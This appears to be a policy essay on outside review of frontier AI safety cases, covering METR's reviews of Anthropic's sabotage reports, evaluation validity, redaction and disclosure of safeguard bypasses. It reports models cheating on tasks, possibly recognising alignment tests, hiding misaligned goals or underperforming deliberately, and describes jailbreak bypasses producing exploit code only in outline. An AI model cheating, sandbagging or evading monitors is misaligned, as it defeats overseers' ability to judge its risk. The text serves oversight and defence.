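Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that METR expected to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. The assumptions included these:

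- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under test.
- The model had no surprising features, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies, that METR didn't know about.
- It did not do large amounts of hidden computation between one visible word and the next.
- Its written reasoning was not misleadingly clear or innocent-looking, and training had not punished it for writing about deception or cheating.
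- It had never, at any point in training, appeared to play dumb in tests, and Anthropic had monitoring that should have caught this.
- Anthropic was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's dangerous abilities.

The last item is useful because the developer then shares responsibility for thinking of the right question. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, which makes it riskier to give a false answer.

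METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact them, and other employees, privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the checklist, but one interview is a very weak check. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew about a problem, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and ten would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Volunteers are not a random sample, and even someone who knew about the problem would have to be asked the right question and answer candidly.

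Asking for more detail worked better. METR followed up on five topics, including how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's case relied partly on reading that reasoning, and a model punished in training for writing down bad intentions may lose them or may only stop writing them down. Anthropic had answered on the checklist that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. Anthropic then corrected its answer and revised parts of the report.

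There is no reason to think that Anthropic's first answer was dishonest. Large companies often don't know exactly what happened in their own training runs, and an attestation records only what the person signing it believes. Calder's reviewer should therefore ask how Calder knows that each important attestation is true. On a separate topic, METR received an explanation of how the increase in effective computing power between models was estimated, but could not verify the numbers directly.

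METR graded its objections by how much they threatened the report's main conclusion. A *minor* issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a *significant* issue created meaningful uncertainty about a claim but didn't overturn the conclusion, and a *critical* issue was likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one had 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the difference between the totals doesn't show how many earlier issues were resolved. METR also didn't list the issues it had dropped, so readers can't tell how often Anthropic produced better evidence and how often it just made a weaker claim.

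Two of the three significant issues in METR's published review concerned Anthropic's reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 might conceal bad goals without having to reason about it in writing, especially given the training pressure, and that the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic assumed. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

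### The March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6

By the next review, the model was more capable and that reassurance had weakened. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, again agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This time, however, METR had two major disagreements with the evidence. Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model recognised its alignment tests as artificial, and it had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own.

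METR also doubted the tests because it had seen examples of bad behaviour. In its own measurements, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although its methods for detecting cheating were not identical for the two models. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

The review started on 11 February 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published two reviews, which it had not done in 2025. One covered the February report and the other covered the March revision, and METR included a list of the objections it had removed in between.

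METR removed two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic's argument focused on reinforcement learning as the source of dangerous goals, when a model could also acquire them in other stages of training. In the first version, METR "mostly agreed" that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals, and in the second version it agreed without that qualifier.

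Because both versions are available, readers can also find changes missing from the list. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 closely enough to be similarly safe. METR first replied that the differences in scale and training were "significant enough" to prevent strong reassurance, and that Anthropic should support its claim with experiments. In the second version, METR called the differences "plausibly significant enough" and dropped the request for experiments. METR says it updated some issues that Anthropic had partly resolved and reworded one minor issue to reveal less about the changes in training, but it doesn't explain this edit specifically.

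Anthropic settled several of METR's objections privately. It had used an automated scan to look for training environments that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR asked for more detail on the results. Anthropic disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then lowered the issue from significant to minor. METR had also questioned why the new model was more willing to help with safety research. It withdrew that objection after Anthropic explained the cause, but the explanation is still not public.

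METR labelled such cases "resolved by private correspondence", so readers at least know that there was an objection and that Anthropic's report doesn't include the answer. The developer would do better to publish the answer in its own report, as Anthropic did with one test of whether the model could deliberately misbehave at a very low rate. Private answers can also make a reviewer more suspicious. Anthropic told METR that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

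The evidence on the model's limits came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. Three first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could reach that level in that time. METR pointed out that people may feel pressure to change their answers when the company follows up only with those who gave worrying ones.

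Anthropic held a veto over the review but let METR publish its criticisms. When the two versions appeared on 12 March, METR (2026) still expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the revised one. For a time, the public could therefore read an evaluation of improvements that the public report didn't yet include.

### The May 2026 review and the same survey

METR examined the survey again when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that AI might automate research. Anthropic had relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they could no longer show the model's limits. This time METR received the questionnaire, and it found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

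The lowest answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed it could, even though a 40% chance is far from "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

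The wording could also have influenced the answers. The survey opened with a statement to employees that it was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR was sceptical that employees could judge this accurately in any case, because its own trials with programmers had led it to distrust people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

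Anthropic had also miscounted. One of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic had treated the missing answer as a no. METR's March review repeated the claim that all five had changed their answers, and METR learned of the error only when it asked for more detail. Reviewers therefore have good reason to request the raw responses to any survey that a release case depends on. The extra detail also helped Anthropic, because after reading summaries of the follow-up conversations, METR had no reason to think that they had put strong pressure on anyone.

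Other objections would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI might speed up progress dramatically well before full automation, for instance by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. Another objection was that Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

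METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field in its months of public use. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report.

METR's severity grades can hide serious flaws in an argument. METR calls an issue critical only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. Outside evidence had persuaded METR of the conclusion, so none of its objections qualified. A reader who skimmed the table of grades would find no critical issues in a case that METR considered inadequate. Calder's reviewer could avoid this by separately grading how badly an objection damages Calder's argument and whether the reviewer thinks the conclusion is false.

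METR again published two versions and advised readers to start with the one that assessed the report as Anthropic had issued it. METR wrote the second version expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing survey answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements employees had been asked to imagine. These corrections would make the report more accurate, but neither would make the case much stronger. Four significant and three minor issues remained.

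### What makes a test valid

A developer with better tests would not need to rely on surveys, but tests can also mislead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is a useful guide to how tests mislead. OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports and their evidence that the result is valid.

Test results depend heavily on the *harness*, the instructions, tools, memory and control software that surround a model during a task. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness to find out what a model can do. Evaluators comparing two models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, they should build the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could mount. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that automatically applied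 one successful bypass to a whole set of malicious hacking requests, exposing a danger that typing prompts by hand would have understated.

Token budgets also make a large difference. In the Institute's simulated hacking exercises, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If Calder 5 completes a network attack in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, the expected cost is $50 ÷ 0.02, or $2,500. Many criminals could afford that, so a 2% success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

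Evaluators should check for errors that push the score up or down. A model may score too high because it found a shortcut or had seen the answers before. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered its estimate to about 6 hours when it stopped counting successes achieved by cheating. A model may score too low because it refused the task, the task was impossible, or it underperformed on purpose. In a release case, the errors that lower the score are usually the dangerous ones, since they make a capable model look safe.

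The checks don't always give a clear answer. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when it had reason to think a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. OpenAI presents both results, and a reviewer should do the same.

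OpenAI asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, and advises them on getting the best performance. This prevents them from underestimating a model because of poor tools, but reviewers who go no further will tend to find what OpenAI already knows how to find, so they should also build their own harness.

OpenAI also warns that giving a simulated attacker too large a budget could exaggerate a problem. That's true at release, but computing gets cheaper and attackers share their methods, so an attack that is too expensive today may be affordable next year. A reviewer can report results at several budgets instead of arguing over the correct one.

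The largest gap, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, is that it does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment. Anthropic's sabotage reports depend on such tests. A reviewer of that kind of case can use the list of possible errors, but will have to work out independently what a valid test would be.

### Reviews that arrive after the release

All three METR reviews came too late to affect the releases they covered. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in early August, before METR officially started its review, which it published on 28 October. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026. METR published its sabotage review five weeks later and its review of the section on automated research after three months.

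Outsiders who test a model before release get much less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, but most entries include a quotation from a published report. The table gives some of the more recent entries.

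| Model | Outside tester | Disclosed length of testing or access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

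None of these reaches the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as suitable for most risks. Apollo Research also had early access to Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed to develop would have taken too long. The developer also needs time after the test. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model six days later. That may be enough time to adjust a filter, but it is hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

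METR's reviews of Anthropic took about ten, four and nine weeks from start to publication. The March review shows that a reviewer who already knows a developer's earlier case can produce a full draft in two weeks. Calder could hand over its case six weeks before the planned launch, leaving two weeks for the first log of objections, two for answers and repairs, one for retesting and one for the decision. Six weeks is a long delay in a competitive industry, but Calder could shorten it if, while the model is still in training, it sends the reviewer the parts of the case that don't depend on final test results.

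A reviewer working before release would also lack evidence from public use. In March, METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and in May the same kind of evidence made the difference to its verdict. Judging by the May review, a pre-release reviewer would probably have had to tell Anthropic that its case was unsupported. Companies might find that harsh, but the alternative is to test the model's safety by releasing it to the public.

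A late review can still matter, because the developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic's sabotage reports are meant to cover later models that are similar enough, so an objection to one report may also weaken the case for the next release. In March, METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% of internal use to nearly all of it. That change would be as useful for later models as for Opus 4.6.

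Anthropic doesn't intend outside review to precede each launch. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. It says it will try to work towards having the review finished before the board considers the report.

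The policy guarantees an outside review in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, requests one. The second is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A heavily redacted report on a model that is dangerous only because it can help make biological weapons therefore needs no outside review unless the Trust requests one.

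### Who can act on an objection

Reviewers can't stop a release themselves. They need to persuade somebody who can, and should know who that is before they start.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when Anthropic's decision relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already created by other companies. Otherwise, a reviewer has to convince the executives who want to release the model, or persuade the directors and trustees to intervene after the executives have decided.

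According to Anthropic, a policy change on 29 April 2026 allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review by the time of the August report, although Anthropic arranged some outside review itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi argues that the Trust should request an outside review next time. A review requested by the trustees would also have readers with some independence from the executives.

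Employees are another audience. Anthropic promises to show at least 200 of them the unredacted report and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. An employee who reads both the report and an outsider's objection may recognize that the objection is right even when the outsider can't prove it.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has more direct power, since it can halt a release or require the company to reduce a risk. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites this testimony as encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know when or why the committee acted.

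The group doubts that the committee is strong enough for the job. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has staff of its own. As of September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of the company it oversees. An outside reviewer could supply some of the expertise the committee lacks, but only if the committee receives the objections directly, not in a summary from the team that wants to launch the model. Calder's reviewer should write into the contract that any critical objection goes to the board, with Calder's written answer, before the launch.

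Regulators have fewer grounds to act on a reviewer's findings. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the committee's powers when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, so they can ask whether the company respects those powers. Under California's SB 53, a developer can also face penalties for breaking its own published safety framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with such laws is weaker than its older one. The older framework has OpenAI working with outside evaluators, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". If a reviewer found that a developer had skipped a test promised in its framework, a regulator could enforce that promise. If the developer ran the test but drew the wrong conclusion, the reviewer would probably have to rely on the company's own directors.

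## Separating and redacting the sensitive material

Two bypasses that customers reported to Calder's support staff still work, and the reviewer has logged this as a critical objection. When the reviewer tries one of them on the release version of Calder 5, the model writes working exploit code in 36 of 60 attempts. The code breaks into a widely used web server through a flaw that the server's maintainers don't know about.

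This finding describes two undisclosed flaws, one in the safeguard, which Calder can repair, and one in the server, which only the maintainers can repair. If the reviewer marks the whole finding confidential and sends it to Calder, the maintainers may never hear about the server flaw. Publishing everything would reveal both flaws to attackers.

### Sorting the finding

The reviewer should divide the finding into passages short enough that each contains one kind of sensitive information, and then answer five questions about each passage:

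1. What does it support in the argument? The 36 successes refute Calder's claim that no serious bypass remains unpatched. The exact wording of the bypass adds nothing for a reader who trusts the reviewer's count.
2. Who could misuse it? Anyone could copy the wording within minutes. The success rate tells an attacker that a bypass is worth looking for, but not where to look.
3. Who needs it? Calder's engineers need the wording to reproduce the fault. The server's maintainers need the exploit code, but they can fix the flaw without knowing how anyone got a model to write it.
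4. When does the danger end? The wording loses most of its value once Calder repairs the safeguard. The exploit code stays dangerous until most people who run the server have updated it.
5. What harmless summary can replace it? Here the public version could state that one bypass reported by a customer still produced working exploit code in 36 of 60 attempts.

A passage should stay in the public version unless the answers give a reason to move it. For each passage the reviewer moves, they record the reason, the permitted readers, the replacement text and a date for reconsidering the decision. Without that date, a passage that was dangerous for three weeks can stay secret for years because nobody reconsiders it.

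Writing the replacement text requires as much care as deciding what to cut. If Calder suggested "in some attempts", the sentence would be true, but most readers would imagine two or three successes. The reviewer should compare each replacement with the original and ask whether someone who saw only the replacement would reach the same view of the release.

Passages that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. If the public version gives the date of the repair and Calder's release notes name the one filter that changed that day, an attacker can tell which safeguard was weak and look for similar weaknesses in it. Someone who did not write the report should therefore try to work out the redacted details from the public version and Calder's other publications. They should also check the file, because text under a black box can often still be copied.

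### Who gets which facts

The table applies the five questions to Calder's finding. The last two columns cover the case where Calder launches the model while the bypass still works, which the reviewer would advise against. No outsider can use the bypass before the launch, so postponing the launch until it is fixed would remove much of the need for secrecy.

| Fact | Calder's engineers | Server's maintainers | Government testers | Calder's board | Public, before the repairs | Public, after the repairs |
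|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Both flaws | The server flaw | Both flaws | Both flaws | The bypass | Both flaws |
| Severity | Full assessment | What an attacker could do to the server | Full assessment | Full assessment | The model writes working exploit code, and the bypass takes little skill | Full assessment |
| Success rate | 36 of 60, with transcripts | Not needed | 36 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 36 of 60, with the result of the retest |
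| Affected component | Exact filter and version | Exact part of the server | Filter and server by name | Filter and server by name | A safeguard against exploit requests | Filter and server by name |
| Method | Exact wording | Exploit code | Exact wording, if they will try it on other models | General description | Nothing | General description |
| Fix | Cause and proposed repair | Cause and any suggested repair | Status and retest | Status, deadline and person responsible | Whether Calder has repaired it | Dates of both repairs |

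The engineers' column is the segregated section, and the maintainers get a separate extract from it. The board needs the exact success rate to decide whether to postpone the launch, because "a bypass exists" could describe a bypass that works once in 10,000 attempts.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much a developer can publish once it has fixed a vulnerability. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapons filters had been off on the contractor platforms for eleven months, and that about 50,000 people had produced about 133 million exchanges there. It also explained that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, and that an attacker could probably have gained access by taking a job with one of its vendors. The disclosure gives considerable detail about the severity, the component and even the method, but little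 that an attacker could use, because Anthropic had fixed the problem in April.

Anthropic cut another incident from the same report completely. It had asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code. The model's review, which Anthropic published, rated the missing incident among the most informative about alignment and suggested that the report could have included an abstracted version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair, but when it listed what it would have addressed with more time, it named only the two that did not concern the redaction.

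A model's opinion of its developer's report is weak evidence, and outsiders who haven't seen the incident can't judge whether the developer could have published an abstracted version. Still, the proposal is the right one to test. A developer that removes an entire incident should have to show that any summary of it, even one sentence giving its type and severity, would be dangerous.

### Waiting for a fix

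Security researchers already have a routine, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, for handling the server flaw. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who confirm it and write a repair. Both sides publish once the repair is available or an agreed deadline passes. Without a deadline, maintainers could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to hurry.

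*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic followed this routine on a large scale. The researchers used the model to look for unknown flaws in real software and found thousands that they believed to be serious. Staff sorted the results and sent the worst to professional security contractors, who checked each one before Anthropic told the maintainers. When the researchers published in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Anthropic could therefore give details of very few, and described some others without naming the software.

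The researchers disclosed that Mythos Preview had found a memory flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, which cloud companies use to keep customers apart on shared computers. They said an attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the host computer, but that the model had not managed to build a fully working exploit. They withheld the program's name and the technical details, so readers learned roughly how serious the flaw was but not where to find it.

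The researchers also published some totals. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. A blog post by flyingpenguin, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, criticizes the model's 244-page system card for giving no count of previously unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity, no disclosure timeline and no false-positive rate. This criticism of the system card is fair, because a developer can publish all four without naming a vulnerable program, and readers need them to judge whether the flaws are serious or trivial.

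Publishing as soon as a repair exists can be too early, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could do this without human help, given a flaw's public catalogue number and the code change that repaired it. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Calder's reviewer should therefore hold the exploit code back until most of the servers have the update, even if the maintainers write the repair in an afternoon.

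The bypass is different because Calder runs the filter on its own computers and can repair it for every customer at once. If customers could download the model's weights, the method would stay dangerous for as long as people used their copies. Calder's repair may also be too narrow. If its engineers block only the reported wording, a small change could bring the bypass back, and attackers could learn what to change from a report describing the method. The reviewer should try several variations before agreeing that the danger has ended.

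Separating the two secrets also keeps one owner from delaying news about the other. The server's maintainers might need three months, while Calder plans to launch in two weeks. The public sentence about the 36 successes doesn't identify the server, so the reviewer can publish it without waiting for the maintainers.

### Sealing a text with a hash

While a passage is secret, readers may worry that somebody will rewrite it before it comes out. The reviewer can rule this out by publishing a *hash commitment*, which uses the same kind of hash as a secure enclave:

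1. The reviewer finishes the sealed text, *D*.
2. A computer generates a long random value, *r*.
3. The reviewer joins the two, calculates the hash *h* = H(*r*, *D*), and publishes *h* with the date.
4. Once the danger has passed, the reviewer publishes *D* and *r*. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches.

The random value matters when the sealed text is easy to guess. Suppose the reviewer seals the sentence "The bypass worked in 36 of 60 attempts" without one. A reader could hash the sentence with every number from 0 to 60 and see which of the 61 versions matches. If *r* is 256 bits long, the reader would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷.

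The commitment also has to stop the person who made it from cheating. To cheat, a reviewer would need to prepare two different texts with the same hash, publish the hash, and choose later which text to reveal. With a good 224-bit hash, finding such a pair takes about 2¹¹² attempts, or 5 × 10³³, which is far beyond any existing computer.

Anthropic used hash commitments in the Mythos Preview write-up. Carlini and colleagues published 224-bit SHA-3 hashes of documents describing flaws and exploits that they could not yet discuss, including attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. Those reports are private, so readers can't calculate from the write-up when each document is due.

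The write-up doesn't mention a random value. This probably matters little for a long technical document, which nobody could guess word for word, but Calder's reviewer should add one for short findings.

A commitment proves that a text existed by a certain date and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the files behind their hashes could be empty. A dishonest reviewer could seal one text that calls Calder 5 safe and another that calls it dangerous, then reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, reviewers should announce how many texts they have sealed and what each one covers, and promise to reveal them all.

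Calder's reviewer should seal each sensitive passage separately, so that the bypass can be published while the server flaw is still secret. A trusted outsider should also hold copies of the texts and the random values. If Calder deletes the only copy of a document, the hash will prove that the document existed, but nobody will be able to read it.

### METR's four criteria

A hash can't show whether a passage should have been secret in the first place. For that, readers need someone who has seen the text before and after the cuts. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions to its pilot sabotage report, using four criteria:

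- **Scope:** the general nature and extent of the redactions.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the developer's public reasons.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions fairly weigh the developer's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction matters to the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR received both the original and redacted versions. It found that the redactions were relatively small and covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred. METR thought it valuable to confirm this publicly so readers could be sure nobody had quietly changed the rest of the text.

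Anthropic gave two reasons for the redactions: preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted passages fit these reasons and considered the overall balance reasonable. It thought publishing any of the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.

Some redactions, however, covered information that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR's view of Claude Opus 4's abilities depended partly on how its *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods, compared with that of an earlier model. Its view of Opus 4.1 also depended on confidential details of how that model differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and the final report said that METR had received an estimate of the increase in compute and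 some details of the differences.

Readers of this summary learned what kind of evidence was missing but not what it showed, so they could not tell whether effective compute had doubled or grown tenfold. METR considered it appropriate to withhold the estimate. A rough range would have been more informative, though it might also have helped competitors.

The case also exposes a flaw in the fourth criterion, which covers only the reviewer's disagreements. The compute estimate had helped METR agree with Anthropic. Taken literally, the criterion would have let METR leave it unmentioned, although a reader who doubted Anthropic's conclusion would have wanted to see it. METR sensibly reported it anyway. Calder's reviewer should ask whether each redaction matters to any conclusion, favourable or not.

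METR applied the same criteria in March 2026 to the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions, each with a footnote. It labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR corrected two of the labels. One passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought the public safety label should have mentioned operational security, meaning the protection of the company's defences.

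These corrections are small, but readers depend on the labels because they can't see anything else. A reader who sees "public safety" will assume that the company is protecting the public, and may be less suspicious than if the label also mentioned the company's own interests.

METR judged that disclosing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR reworded only one objection for confidentiality, and said that this removed nothing important to its major conclusions.

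The criteria miss some withheld evidence because they cover only what the developer wrote down and then cut. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave its private answers to METR out of the report. METR again drew on non-public material for its May review of the section on automated research. A developer could avoid redactions entirely by keeping every sensitive fact out of the draft and sending it to the reviewer in a message. Calder's reviewer should therefore apply the criteria to any private evidence that a conclusion depends on, wherever it came from.

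Anthropic has since written the four criteria into its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 lists law, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons to redact a Risk Report, but notes that there may be others. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and to try to give a brief justification for each. This improves on its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which opened with a general notice that the internal version contained more proprietary information, material useful to attackers, and preliminary analyses. Readers can't tell from a general notice which arguments rest on withheld evidence. There is also little reason to withhold preliminary analyses, since a company can publish them labelled as preliminary.

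### When the subject itself is dangerous

For chemical and biological weapons, the answer to the fourth question is often "never". There is no equivalent of a software patch to protect people from a new pathogen, so a dangerous passage may have to stay secret permanently. A hash commitment is less useful here, because the reviewer may never be able to reveal the text.

The public then has to rely on a specialist who has read everything, such as SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's chapters on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic left the outline of its February report visible. The contents list shows that the chapter on known weapons covers the threat, the relevant models, their abilities and the company's safeguards, and it marks a whole appendix as redacted.

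*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a LessWrong post about Claude Mythos 5.1, treats SecureBio's work as a minimum standard for major releases. Under this approach, the assessor sees all the non-public data behind the developer's judgement, gets answers to follow-up questions, and then draws public conclusions. Anthropic had judged that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel weapon, but disclosed no outside assessment of the non-public evidence for this. Based on the public evidence, the post agrees with Anthropic's judgement, but it finds the missing outside check highly concerning. SecureBio reviews Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, so a model can launch between reviews.

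The post also shows how much an outsider can criticise without hazardous information. Anthropic's judgement relied heavily on human experts, and its public account suggests there may have been fewer than ten, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, people had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The post estimates that people received two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

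In a biological review, the public version can usually include the number of experts, the time they had, the model's budget and the score needed to pass, because none of these figures would help anyone build a weapon. The test questions and the model's answers go into a segregated section. Publishing the pass mark also lets outsiders notice when it changes. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons had changed from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise.

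Anthropic's policy requires it to show every section of a reviewed Risk Report to at least one outside reviewer, but allows it to divide the sections among specialists. This keeps biological details away from people who don't need them, but it can also mean that nobody outside the company reads the whole argument. If the biology chapter relies on a filter that the security chapter describes as weak, each reviewer may see only half of the problem. One person should read all the chapters, with the hazardous details summarised if necessary, and check where they depend on one another.

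### Government-only readers

Some findings need a reader with a security clearance, or one who can compare several companies. In the United States, that reader is usually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, has similar voluntary arrangements.

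A government tester can send a detailed finding to the developer while the public gets a short account. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, then disclosed their severity, the attack's success rate and the affected product, which let readers judge how serious the problem had been without being able to repeat the attack.

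The British institute's public summary of its Mythos Preview tests, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, follows a similar pattern. It reports that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take professionals days. It also states that the testers had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access. These conditions belong in the public summary because readers might otherwise think the model had attacked networks unprompted.

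Governments can protect company secrets reasonably well. US law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, and freedom-of-information laws in both countries exempt much commercial and security information. But the public often can't find out whether the government acted on what it learned. Neither institute can block a release. Calder's reviewer could at least publish which government body received the segregated section and when, and invite that body to say whether it disagrees with the public conclusion.

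Governments also have their own uses for security flaws. US agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to report an unknown flaw to the software's maker or keep it for espionage. If Calder's reviewer sent the server flaw only to a government, the maintainers might not hear about it for years. The contract should require the reviewer or Calder to tell the maintainers directly, whatever else they do with the finding.

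### What the law lets developers withhold

Laws on redaction mostly cover documents that the developer has to publish. Redactions to a reviewer's own report depend on the contract, unless the report contains something that another law restricts.

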